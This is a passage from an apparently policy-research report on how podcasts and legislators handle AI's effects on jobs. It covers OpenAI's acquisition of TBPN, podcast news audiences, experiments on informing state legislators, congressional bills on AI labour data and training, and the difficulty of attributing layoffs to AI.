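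Lehane told Semafor that the show would be more effective the more people recognised it as independent (*OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem*, 2026). This gives OpenAI a reason to tolerate some criticism, though mainly the kind that makes the show credible without doing the company much harm. Lehane weakened his argument when he compared the deal to sponsored content and to the channels that sports teams run, because people don't expect a team's channel to investigate the team.

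Martin Peers of The Information, a technology news site, thought the promise was irrelevant because TBPN would never have done a hard-hitting piece on OpenAI anyway. If he is right, the public lost little scrutiny through the sale. Jonathan Hunt, a media executive at HubSpot, also thought ownership mattered little. Hunt (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s TBPN deal shows how talent, media, and influence are collapsing* that audiences care whether they trust the hosts, not who pays them. HubSpot is a software company that has bought several media businesses itself. Hunt's argument may explain why viewers would stay, but they could keep trusting the hosts even if the coverage became more favourable to OpenAI.

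A better test would compare how the hosts treated OpenAI and its competitors, and which guests came, before and after the sale. Axios doubted that rival companies would still send their executives. If they stay away, viewers will hear less from people who disagree with OpenAI, even if the hosts are fair. This matters for the debate about jobs because the heads of AI companies disagree widely, as Amodei and Huang do.

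### How many people get news from podcasts

In early 2026 about 45% of Americans aged 12 and over, roughly 130 million people, listened to or watched podcasts each week, according to Net Influencer's *More than half of Americans now listen to podcasts monthly*. Fewer use them to follow the news. In an August 2025 Pew survey, 32% of US adults said they got news from podcasts at least sometimes, including 10% who did so often, up from 22% in 2020 who got news from them at least sometimes (Coleman 2025, *Podcasts and News Fact Sheet*).

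Television still reaches about twice as many people with news as podcasts do. In August 2026, 63% of adults got news from television at least sometimes (Atske, 2026, *News Platform Fact Sheet*). Radio was also ahead of podcasts as a news source in 2025, at 44%, although Americans spent slightly more time on podcasts than on talk radio that year (Pew Research Center, *Study shows Americans now listen to podcasts more than talk radio*).

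The shares are smaller when surveys ask about a single week. The Reuters Institute's *The changing shape and new economics of news podcasting* puts weekly use of news podcasts at 15% in the United States, 11% in Norway and 7% in Britain. Fewer than 2% of people across the countries it surveys call podcasts their main source of news. The two American figures are compatible because someone who gets news from podcasts "sometimes" may not do so every week.

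| US adults | Get news from podcasts at least sometimes, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 39% |
| Aged 30–49 | 39% |
| Aged 50–64 | 29% |
| Aged 65 and over | 18% |
| College degree | 38% |
| High school or less | 27% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 33% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 32% |

Podcasts therefore reach young people and graduates best. Many of them do office work that is exposed to AI, or hope to, so a podcast warning about entry-level office jobs could reach the right audience. But the Reuters Institute also found that users of news podcasts are unusually interested in the news. They mostly use podcasts to learn more about stories they have already read elsewhere, so podcasts may be better at deepening their knowledge than at alerting people who have never heard of a risk.

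Podcasts also cannot be the direct source of most Americans' pessimism about AI and jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. If 32% of adults get news from podcasts at least sometimes, then even if all of them expect fewer jobs, at least 39% of adults expect fewer jobs but rarely or never get news from podcasts. Some of that 39% may still have got the idea from a friend who listens, or from a journalist who reported what a guest said.

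### The audiences of technology shows

TBPN averaged around 70,000 viewers an episode across several platforms, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Roush (2026). It had about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. By contrast, almost a quarter of people in the United States saw content from Joe Rogan in one week of 2025, according to the BBC's *Social media now main source of news in US, research suggests*. Seeing a clip on social media is not equivalent to watching a three-hour programme, but Rogan's audience is clearly hundreds of times larger.

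Edison Research's *The Top 50 Podcasts in the U.S. Q1 2026* (2026) lists no technology show among the ten podcasts with the widest reach in the first quarter of 2026. Joe Rogan's show came first, followed by the true-crime show Crime Junkie and The New York Times' news podcast The Daily. The top ten did not include Lex Fridman's or Dwarkesh Patel's long interviews with scientists and AI researchers, The New York Times' technology podcast Hard Fork, or All-In, on which four technology investors discuss business and politics.

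Much less is known about who listens to these four shows than about podcast listeners in general, partly because of how researchers measure audiences. Edison asked 5,163 weekly podcast users which shows they had listened to or watched in the past week. If TBPN's 70,000 viewers were all Americans, they would be about one in 1,900 of the country's 130 million weekly podcast users, and Edison's sample would include about three of them. Even if a different 70,000 people watched each weekday, the sample would include only about 14, too few to estimate the audience's age, education or politics. A survey of this size would include more listeners of a larger technology show, but few of the policymakers among them.

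Descriptions of TBPN's audience therefore come from reporters, the show's guests and people with a commercial interest. NPR mentioned founders, wealthy investors and executives. The Wall Street Journal found the show popular with "Silicon Valley power players", who considered it more supportive of their industry than traditional news outlets. Lehane spoke of developers, entrepreneurs and "thought leaders in AI". The guest list makes these descriptions plausible, but none of them includes the number of viewers who work in government or advise people who do. If 100 congressional staff watched regularly, they would be one viewer in 700, too few to noticeably change the size of the total audience.

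### Reaching the public and reaching insiders

A podcast can affect politics by reaching many people directly. Listeners who come to see AI as a threat to jobs may donate to a candidate who talks about it, or change how they vote. A programme with a small audience can also matter if its listeners advise officials, lobby them or fund campaigns. An investor might hear on a podcast that AI agents can now do a junior analyst's work and repeat it to a senator at dinner, and the senator might then take it as something the industry knows to be true.

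Andrew Yang's interview with Rogan is the best-documented example of the direct route on automation and jobs. It brought him donors, but the evidence that it changed listeners' minds about automation is almost entirely anecdotal. There is better evidence of a link between Rogan and which party young men vote for, but it doesn't cover their beliefs about AI.

Evidence for the route through insiders is mostly anecdotal. Yang thought his interview with Sam Harris had helped him at a Democratic fundraiser and with Rogan. But he was recalling events from a year and a half earlier, and he couldn't know what would have happened without it.

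All-In has a more direct link to government, because one of its hosts, the investor David Sacks, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. But he was also a wealthy donor with many other connections, and his appointment does not show that anything said on the podcast changed policy on jobs.

The better-documented cases of insiders' warnings reaching politicians involved writing. Bernie Sanders cited Amodei's forecast in his own report, and Shumer's essay led Fox Business to question two members of Congress. A message can also change when one insider repeats another's, as when Shumer turned Amodei's "could" into "would". A senator who hears a forecast third-hand from an investor may never learn that it was originally stated only as a possibility.

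Many insiders are employers, so they can also affect jobs without going through government. A show for founders and executives could influence their plans for hiring and using AI, as the video on displacement influenced managers' plans in Merritt and colleagues' experiment. TBPN's enthusiasm may have little effect on regular viewers who already share it, and a guest who warned of job losses might affect them more.

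Influence through a mass audience is easier to study than influence through insiders. Researchers can poll a mass audience or compare places where more and fewer people listen, as Ash and colleagues did with Rogan. To trace influence through insiders, they would need officials or their staff to say where they heard an argument, or to find a podcast cited in testimony, a speech or a lobbying document. Private conversations leave no such record, so the lack of evidence for influence through insiders is not strong evidence that it is unimportant.

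### Detail and challenge in long interviews

People who like news podcasts often say they value the time guests have to explain themselves. Vanessa, a 33-year-old American who took part in the Reuters Institute's research, said that long discussions let experts "break down complex topics" more engagingly than short television segments or articles do. The institute heard from only 50 regular users in three countries, and people who disliked long interviews would not have been among them. But Pew's survey also suggests that depth appeals to listeners. Among Americans who get news from podcasts, 69% at least sometimes listen to ones that explain a subject in depth, and 58% to ones that summarise the day's news.

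A short television segment on AI and jobs often has time only for the most alarming number. A podcast guest with two hours can explain why exposure to AI does not mean job loss, which occupations a forecast covers, and what would have to happen before firms dismissed anyone.

More time does not guarantee harder questions, however. PPC Land's *OpenAI buys TBPN, the tech show that never asked hard questions* makes the criticism in its headline. Elizabeth Spiers, a media strategist who co-founded the website Gawker, told NPR that the hosts generally believed most of what happens in Silicon Valley is good for society, and that their coverage reflected this. Both criticisms are of the show before OpenAI owned it. The hosts already had reason to be friendly, because viewers came to see famous executives, and an executive who disliked an interview could easily go on another programme.

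Listeners may not make up for this with their own scepticism. Of the Americans who get news from podcasts, 23% trust it more than news from other sources and 53% trust it about the same. The share who trust it more is 31% among Republicans and 15% among Democrats. If a guest presents an estimate of exposure as a forecast of job losses and the host doesn't challenge it, most listeners will trust it at least as much as if they had read it in a newspaper.

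Still, friendly hosts sometimes get guests to say things that others can check. When Zuckerberg told Rogan that AI would probably do a mid-level engineer's work in 2025, he named a kind of job and a deadline, so anyone could later compare the prediction with what happened. Journalists and economists can check such claims afterwards, as they did with Yang's figures on factory jobs, but many people who heard the claim will never see the correction.

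A host can do some of it during the interview. Amodei's forecast would have been much more informative if an interviewer had had him explain where the 50% came from, which jobs he counted as entry-level, and what unemployment rate in 2027 would make him doubt it. Those questions take a few minutes, which even a television interviewer can spare. Whether the host knows enough to recognise a weak answer and will risk annoying the guest matters more than the length of the programme.

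## What studies of local officials and state legislators found

Private conversations between insiders and politicians leave little evidence, but researchers can ask officials what they think, or send them information and see how they respond. Few have done this for AI, and even fewer have asked about jobs. Most of the studies predate 2024, and the main ones on state legislators began about a year before ChatGPT came out, so they are better evidence of what officials knew early on than of what they know now.

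### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. The officials were concerned, optimistic and uncertain about AI. They expected it to increase surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also to help with innovation and infrastructure. Many said they felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

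This gives some support to the complaint that policymakers do not understand AI, since many said so themselves. But decisions about AI range from buying software for a town hall to regulating employers, and an official who felt poorly informed about most of them could still have noticed that local firms had stopped hiring graduates. Officials who admit they are poorly informed may also know more than colleagues who have never thought about the subject.

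Any change in opinion between the two waves is hard to attribute to ChatGPT alone. In March 2023 Elon Musk and more than 1,000 others called for a pause in developing the largest AI systems. Public concern about AI was also rising sharply at the time, and local officials would have seen the same news. With about 500 people in each wave, differences of up to about six points could also be due to chance.

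Other surveys of local officials have treated AI mainly as a tool for government. *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) used an October 2020 survey of 690 local officials. ICMA, an association of city and county managers, ran a survey on AI in local services in April and May 2024 and received 635 responses, mostly from chief administrators. CivicPulse's *Polarization in America* (2025) reports a September 2025 survey in which 80% of local officials saw value in online calendars but agreed less about more complex tools, including AI. A city manager may want a chatbot to answer residents' questions and have no view on whether chatbots will put the region's call-centre workers out of work.

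### State legislators on automating work

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, inviting them to take a survey on AI policy. Only 129 offices replied, fewer than 2%, though they came from 44 states.

In the question about work, respondents were told that AI would probably automate many tasks, that some people expected this to make work less tedious and raise living standards, and that others expected more unemployment and inequality. They then chose whether the risks or the benefits were greater, with no neutral option. Respondents answered similar questions about four other uses of AI. The table shows the share who thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The last column weights each party by its share of the sample.

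| Use of AI | Democrats | Republicans | Both parties, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending products, news and other content | 53% | 48% | 50% |
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 41% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 30% |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% | 29% |
| Automating labour | 30% | 18% | 22% |

Legislators were therefore less worried about automating labour than about any of the other uses. But the question combined unemployment with inequality, living standards and tedious work. A legislator who expected both higher unemployment and greater prosperity could reasonably have said that the benefits were greater, so the 78% may include some who expected job losses.

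Respondents also had little reason to think of office jobs. The survey introduced AI with examples such as diagnosing skin cancer, blocking spam and helping to run factories and warehouses. ChatGPT, which can draft legal letters, had not yet been released. Legislators who had warehouse workers in mind in 2021 might judge the risks differently now if asked about junior lawyers.

Jacobson and colleagues thought the 12-point gap between the parties might be an early sign of division over automation and jobs. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so even if all of them answered, the gap comes from about 13 worried Democrats and 15 worried Republicans. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, but it is much less likely to produce one as large as the 33-point gap on policing.

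The low response rate may matter more than the small sample, because people who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in AI than those who don't. The respondents were similar to state legislators in general in sex and length of service, but 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of all legislators. Staff could also answer on a legislator's behalf, so some replies may reflect aides' opinions.

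In the survey, 65% of respondents preferred to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more about how to do it. Formal government regulation was supported by 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. This matters for the complaint about ignorance, because a legislature that doesn't employ people who understand AI has to rely on outsiders.

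The parties also differed over which outsiders to listen to. When Jacobson and colleagues asked respondents to rank seven sources of advice, Republicans placed private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On AI's social and ethical effects, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average. If these preferences have lasted, Republicans may give more weight than Democrats to a warning from the head of an AI company, while both parties might give similar weight to one from economists.

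The laws that states passed at the time suggest that jobs were a minor concern. Jacobson and colleagues list 19 measures specifically about AI that legislatures passed between 2019 and 2022. Two of them dealt with AI's effects on the number or kind of jobs, and both were ways of gathering information. A California measure required local agencies to report on job losses due to AI, and Illinois set up a task force on the future of work.

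In 2019 Illinois also required employers to tell applicants if AI would review their video interviews, and to get their consent. The bill left its House committee without debate and passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed and hired. Legislators who agree that AI poses a problem for workers may disagree once a remedy places demands on employers.

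### Stories and expertise in emails to legislators

The same state legislators had just taken part in an experiment testing whether stories about a subject as technical as AI would attract as much attention as expert information. For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021.

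Schiff and Schiff randomly assigned each office one of six email messages. Some told a story, some gave factual information with a fact sheet, and the control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each type came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics and society. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Every email also invited the office to a webinar on AI for state legislators.

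An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information increased engagement by 28% compared with the control, and stories by 34%.

These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices in the control group engaged. If 5% did, with about 2,430 offices in each group, about 122 would have engaged in the control group, 156 after expert information and 163 after a story. The difference between stories and expert information would be seven offices nationwide. Schiff and Schiff sensibly concluded only that stories were as effective as expert information.

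The control email may have made the fact sheet and the story look more effective than they were. A busy aide has more reason to click on either one than on the home page of an unfamiliar organisation, so some of the increase could have come from having something specific to click on, whatever its subject.

The ethical version attracted as much engagement as the economic one, among both Republicans and Democrats, so researchers and campaigners did not have to present AI as a race with China to get legislators' attention. But neither of the published examples was about job losses, and the result does not show how legislators would have responded to a warning about them.

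Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI also engaged more than those in states that had. Schiff and Schiff saw a dilemma in this, because legislatures with few staff probably need outside information most but are least likely to follow up on it. Staffing was not randomly assigned, however, so other differences between the states may explain part of the pattern.

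### Why a click is weak evidence of learning

Schiff and Schiff wrote that stories appeared to "help legislators get up to speed quickly", but clicks on a fact sheet and webinar attendance can't show whether legislators learned anything. Someone who opens a fact sheet may close it without reading it, or may be an aide who never mentions it to the legislator. Attending a webinar takes more effort, but people can attend without paying attention. To measure learning, the researchers would have had to ask all the groups factual questions some weeks later.

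Some researchers measure interest by whether people open an email, but this is weaker evidence still, because people usually decide after seeing only the sender and the subject line. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails—but only Democrats* (*Phys.org*, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers sent 6,509 state legislators two emails about childhood adversity and behavioural health. Some legislators received figures for their own state on how common the problem was, some also received figures on what it cost the state, and a control group received only national figures. The local economic data led more Democrats to open the emails, but not more Republicans. An estimate of how many jobs a state might lose to AI could have the same partisan effect, although the subjects are very different.

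Whether senders tell their own story may also matter. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes a series of trials on substance use. Legislators' offices clicked on a fact sheet more often when the sender wrote about a personal experience of substance use or personal reasons for studying it. When the sender told someone else's story, offices were less likely to open the email, answer it or click on the fact sheet.

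This result can be consistent with the AI experiment, in which stories about other people worked, because the control emails differed. Those in the Penn State trials contained information on the subject, while those in the AI experiment only described the sender. A story about a stranger may attract more attention than a description of a think tank, but no more than the facts do. If the substance-use result also applies to AI, a letter from a translator who has lost work to AI should get more attention than a campaign group's account of what happened to that translator.

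### Whether information changes legislators' positions

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) measured how often legislators cosponsored bills, or publicly added their names in support, which is closer to what campaigners want. He worked with a staffer in a state legislature who gave members technical, nonpartisan briefings, one at a time, on bills affecting military veterans. Zelizer chose at random which bills each legislator would hear about, so he could compare cosponsorship with and without a briefing.

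*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) found that briefings made legislators 60% more likely to cosponsor a bill. The increase was about five percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 8% to 13%. Most legislators still did not cosponsor the bills they had heard about, but a sponsor trying to build a majority would welcome the extra cosponsors.

The staffer criticised one bill for a drafting flaw, and legislators who heard about the flaw were less likely to cosponsor or vote for the bill. This is good evidence that they took in what they were told. If the briefings had worked only by drawing attention to a bill, or because legislators wanted to please the staffer, the critical briefing should have raised support too. This evidence comes from a single bill, but clicks and opened emails can't provide a test like this.

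Legislators already inclined to support a bill became more supportive when given better information, but those unlikely to support it remained unconvinced, so the two groups came no closer together. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg had similarly found that information about automation shifted voters' views in different directions depending on what they already believed. Briefing every legislator on AI and jobs might therefore make positions firmer on both sides without leading to a new law.

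The source of the information also seems to matter. Camp and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016 with 81 legislators and 16 veterans' bills, and added a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and knew its members well. He and the staffer gave the same information face to face to different legislators. The advocate met 22 of the 24 assigned to him but did not make them more supportive. The staffer met 25 of 29, and they were over ten points more likely to support the bills he covered than legislators without a briefing. Much of that difference arose because he happened to cover more popular bills. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the effect of his briefings at four points.

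Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments by email in another state, with about 200 legislators each. Lobbyists for colleges and universities sent information about student aid or building grants and asked legislators to support the programmes publicly on Twitter. The information had no detectable effect on how many did so. In the last experiment, no legislator in either group tweeted support. At least some offices saw the emails, because they replied, often with a form letter thanking the lobbyist.

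A tweet is an odd test of lobbying, since lobbyists may prefer to work in private and legislators can support a programme without saying so online. Even so, these experiments show that getting a legislator's attention may achieve little. Many studies of engagement would have counted an office's reply to a lobbyist's email as a success, even though the legislator's public position had not changed.

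Camp and colleagues think legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than people with a cause to promote. That would be a problem for most people who have warned about AI and jobs, since they run AI companies, lead campaigns or work for think tanks. A legislature's own researchers might have more influence if they presented the same evidence. But the 2016 comparison used only one staffer and one advocate, so it may partly reflect how good each was at explaining a bill.

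Veterans' bills were also an easy case. They were already before the legislature, few politicians want to oppose veterans, and a briefing could explain what each bill would do and cost. A legislator who hears a forecast that AI will eliminate half of entry-level office jobs would still not know which bill to support, because the forecast could be a reason to pay for retraining, tax automation, or wait for better data.

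### Lawmakers' ratings of their own knowledge

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Raasch (2023) of Fox News asked members of Congress to rate their understanding of AI from one to ten. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, gave herself 1.5. Representatives Ted Lieu and Don Bacon each said five, Mark Takano said five or six, and Nancy Mace said eight or nine. All the members he interviewed agreed that Congress needed to learn more.

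These self-ratings measure confidence as much as knowledge. Lieu had studied computer science but rated himself lower than Mace rated herself, perhaps because he had a better idea of how much there was to know. The members were also rating their understanding of the technology rather than of the labour market.

Jay Obernolte, who has a master's degree in AI, was already a member of the House when Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, told Raasch that he did not think anyone in Congress was an expert on the subject. A legislature may not need many members with such training, because those who lack the time to study a bill often follow colleagues they trust. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) found that cues from colleagues determined far more of legislators' positions than earlier studies had suggested.

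He also argued that uninformed laws usually reflect failures of institutions, such as committees, research offices and staff, more than the ignorance of individual members. In his example, the Texas House voted unanimously in 1971 to honour Albert DeSalvo, better known as the Boston Strangler, for his work in "population control". The member who proposed the resolution meant it as a prank on colleagues who did not read what they voted for. Whether the few members and staff whom the others rely on are well informed about AI matters more than how all 535 members of Congress would score on a quiz about it.

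Aides are an important part of this group, but there is little evidence of what they think about AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) describes a survey of House and Senate staff by CNCT Capitol Pulse. In results published in February 2026, 57% of aides preferred a "reasonable combination" of federal and state rules on AI to a single federal mandate. The word "reasonable" probably raised support for that option. The question was about who should regulate AI, so the answers don't show what effect aides expect it to have on jobs.

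The institute puts the average age of the 12,000 congressional aides at 27. Many are therefore early in office careers, and their work includes drafting and summarising documents, which AI does well. They may take warnings about entry-level jobs more personally than the members they work for do, though nobody seems to have asked them about this.

### The missing survey on AI and jobs

No published survey since the start of 2025 appears to have asked American legislators what they expect AI to do to employment. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (October 2025) reported that state legislators had addressed the risk of job losses only in limited ways, with proposals ranging from teaching AI skills to taxing New York businesses that automate jobs. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers tout states’ agility in responding to AI’s effects on labor market*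 (2026) describes a conference panel at which a Connecticut Democrat and a Utah Republican agreed that states were better placed than the federal government to help workers through education and retraining. Legislators who speak on such panels have presumably thought more about the subject than most of their colleagues.

Researchers could ask legislators the same questions that pollsters ask the public, such as whether AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. They could also ask factual questions about employment so far. Without such a comparison, there is no good basis for claiming that legislators understand the risk better or worse than voters do.

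The main difficulty in surveying state legislators would be getting them to answer. Even if the 129 offices in the 2021–2022 survey had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been nearly nine points, and too few Democrats replied to compare the parties reliably. Working from inside a legislature might help, since the staffer in Camp and colleagues' experiment met 86% of the legislators assigned to him.

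## What Congress and the British Parliament have done, 2025 to 2026

American legislators' statements, bills and hearings suggest that many members of both parties know about AI's risk to jobs, though no recent survey has asked them what effect they expect. They have responded mainly with proposals to collect data and train workers, none of which appears to have become law by early December 2026. The British government also relies largely on training, and has set up a unit to monitor AI's effects on work.

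### Sorting members of Congress by their statements

In 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news site NOTUS, collected public statements and bills on AI from as many members of Congress as possible. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 of the 535 members as critical of AI, positive about it, or mixed. Of the Republicans in this group, nearly 70% were positive and fewer than 15% were critical. Of the Democrats, nearly 60% were critical and fewer than 15% were positive.

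These labels are a poor guide to members' views on jobs. Mathur counted members as critical if they supported almost any safeguard, citing a remark by Senator Ron Wyden about privacy as an example. The example of a positive member was Senator Mike Lee, who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure. Someone who wants data centres built quickly may also expect AI to eliminate many office jobs.

Mathur emailed every member to check the results. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements. A dozen Democrats moved out of the critical group, mostly after their press officers complained that the label was too simple. That left nearly 60% of the 134 Democrats in the group, or about 80 people, so it must have started with roughly 92, or 69%. Only one Democrat objected to being called positive, and the only Republican request came from an aide who wanted a member moved from mixed to positive.

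Dave Min of California was one of the Democrats whose label changed. He had said at a roundtable that if Congress did not prepare for AI, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After Mathur's email, he sent a statement praising AI's "tremendous innovation" and mentioning its "potentially huge impacts on our workforce". He was clearly aware of the risk to jobs both times. Letting members correct their labels removes some mistakes, but it also lets them choose how they appear. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that the AI industry was spending heavily on the election, which gave Democrats a reason not to look hostile to it.

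*What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for statements by each member of Congress. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored how "AGI-pilled" each member was, meaning how seriously he or she took the prospect of human-level AI. The exercise cost about $300. It identified "roughly 20" members who took the prospect seriously, and the post lists 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

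The author checked many of the quotations and some of the scores, but acknowledged that the scores were noisy and that Claude had made at least one small mistake. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members. That leaves about 384 with usable statements, far more than Mathur's 256, so the two exercises must have had different standards for how much evidence was enough. Members who have said nothing in public may still have a view. A commenter who worked in politics said that a member can also voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it.

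Taking human-level AI seriously also doesn't necessarily mean worrying about jobs. The post describes seven of the 21 as concerned only or mainly with winning an AI race, and mentions job loss as a particular concern of only one, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut.

Bills are better evidence, because a member who sponsors one has at least chosen a problem and a remedy. At least 20 of the 100 senators (12 Democrats, seven Republicans and Sanders) put their names to one or more of the bills and letters on AI and jobs described below. Only three of them, Sanders, Josh Hawley and Mike Rounds, are on the forum's list, so the other 17 acted on jobs even though GPT-4o had not classified them as expecting human-level AI.

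### The six bills of 2025 and early 2026

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, counted six bills between 15 March 2025 and 15 March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* identifies better data and more training as their two main priorities.

The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, has the most demanding data requirements. Under the bill's text in U.S. Congress records, companies would have 30 days after each quarter ends to tell the Labor Department how many people they had laid off substantially because of AI. They would also have to report hiring, retraining and unfilled positions due to AI, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?* The department would publish the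 results and analyse the net effect on employment twice a year. It would also write rules on which companies the law covers, based on their workforce, revenue and industry (Workplace Privacy Report (2025)).

Hawley justified the bill by saying that "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20 percent" within five years. That range is the forecast of one company head, Amodei, and few specialists share it. Hawley had clearly heard the warning, but he attributed it to experts in general.

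Three Democratic senators, Mazie Hirono, Adam Schiff and Lisa Blunt Rochester, introduced the Workforce of the Future Act in December 2025. It would require the departments of Labor, Education and Commerce to report on which industries and occupations AI is most likely to affect, and which groups would gain or lose (Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025)). It would also provide tens of millions of dollars in training grants, according to FedScoop. A total of $70 million would be about $10 for each of the roughly 7 million Americans who are now unemployed.

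Two others, the AI Workforce Training Act and the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, are about training. Together, the six bills offer workers help through pilot schemes, grants and tax credits for employers. GovAI doubts whether such programmes could grow fast enough if AI's effects arrived sooner, or were worse, than those of earlier technologies.

The Economy of the Future Commission Act would set up a commission to study AI's effect on jobs. Jay Obernolte and the California Democrat Sara Jacobs introduced the House version, according to The Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI. Obernolte backed the study even though he had already rejected the idea that AI would leave fewer jobs overall.

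### The Banks-Hickenlooper bill

Republican Senator Jim Banks introduced the sixth bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, in December 2025 with Republican Jon Husted and Democrats John Hickenlooper and Maggie Hassan. The 59-page bill would address the shortage of data in several ways.

It would add questions about AI to five federal surveys, including how often people use it, for which tasks, and how it affects their work. It would let the Labor Department hire up to 20 AI specialists and set up a research hub. AI companies and their customers could share anonymised data on how people use AI at work, and the government could not use those data to enforce regulations against them. Employers would have to say in mass layoff notices whether AI was a substantial factor.

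The most unusual part would have the Labor Department publish annual forecasts of employment in at least 15 occupations that AI might affect, with ranges for two, four and eight years ahead. Each range would normally run from the 20th to the 80th percentile, meaning that the forecasters saw a 20% chance of employment falling below it and a 20% chance of employment rising above it. If the forecasters were well calibrated, about 60% of outcomes would fall inside the ranges. A share of only 30% would indicate that they had been overconfident.

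The department would then have to score its forecasts in public and compare them with simpler ones, such as an extension of past trends or a language model's predictions. No one has held the best-known warnings about AI and jobs to that standard. Scoring would be complicated because the forecasts would leave out recessions, wars and pandemics. If there were a recession, officials would have to estimate how many paralegals had lost their jobs because of it and how many because of AI.

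The bill would authorise $18 million over five years for the forecasts, and nothing extra for the survey questions or the hub. It would also pay for a study of "rapid artificial intelligence adjustment assistance" for displaced workers. The department would have two years to complete the study, and this part of the bill would provide nothing to workers who lost their jobs in the meantime.

### Why it is hard to blame a layoff on AI

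Several of these proposals depend on employers knowing, and admitting, that AI caused a job loss. Suppose a firm's sales fall at the same time as it installs a customer support chatbot, and it lays off 100 support staff. The fall in sales alone would have led it to cut 60 jobs, and the chatbot alone 80. One manager could reasonably say that AI accounted for 40 of the layoffs, since the other 60 would have happened anyway. Another could say 80, since that is how many jobs the chatbot made unnecessary. The PREPARE Act would require a good-faith estimate of the percentage due to AI, so 40% and 80% would both comply.

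The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) says that employers may also have reasons to misstate AI's role in job cuts. A firm may blame AI to look innovative when the real cause is slow sales or past over-hiring, a practice known as "AI-washing". It may also play down AI's role to avoid alarming its staff or encouraging a tax. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI Layoff Announcements Are a Poor Proxy for AI’s Impact on Jobs* (2026) adds that counts of job losses do not measure AI's net effect on jobs.

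An employer can report honestly and still miss AI's role in its layoffs. If a translation agency loses its customers to a rival that uses AI, it may attribute its layoffs to falling demand. The Congressional Research Service describes a similar problem with trade. From 2004 to 2011, employers told the government that moving work abroad had led to mass layoffs of an average of 11,000 workers a year. Later research linked imports from China to the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year in the same period. The two figures measure different things, since the first covers only mass layoffs in which the employer itself moved work abroad, but anyone relying on it alone would have missed most of the job losses linked to trade.

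A report on AI and employment from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a North Carolina Democrat, shows how easily the causes of job cuts get mixed up. It includes nearly 48,000 cuts at UPS, which it describes as part of a "turnaround plan", and about 15,000 at Microsoft, which it describes as coming while the company moved money into AI infrastructure. Cutting staff to pay for data centres is a consequence of the AI boom, but it is not displacement, because AI has not taken over the work. The report also calls for better federal data.

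Existing statistics are a poor substitute. The monthly payroll survey shows employment by industry but not by occupation, and the official occupation figures pool three years of data. Neither records why employment changed. Beech (2026) points out in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* that surveys of firms' AI use often allow only a yes-or-no answer, and that researchers can't easily link the answers to what happened to the firms' workers. Better statistics on occupations and AI use would let researchers compare firms and jobs without asking anyone to name a cause.

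### Disclosure rules in the states

Three states have gone further than Congress. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers above a certain size to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and some states have their own versions. New York added a question about AI to its notices in 2025. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that none of the notices cited AI in the year after the change.

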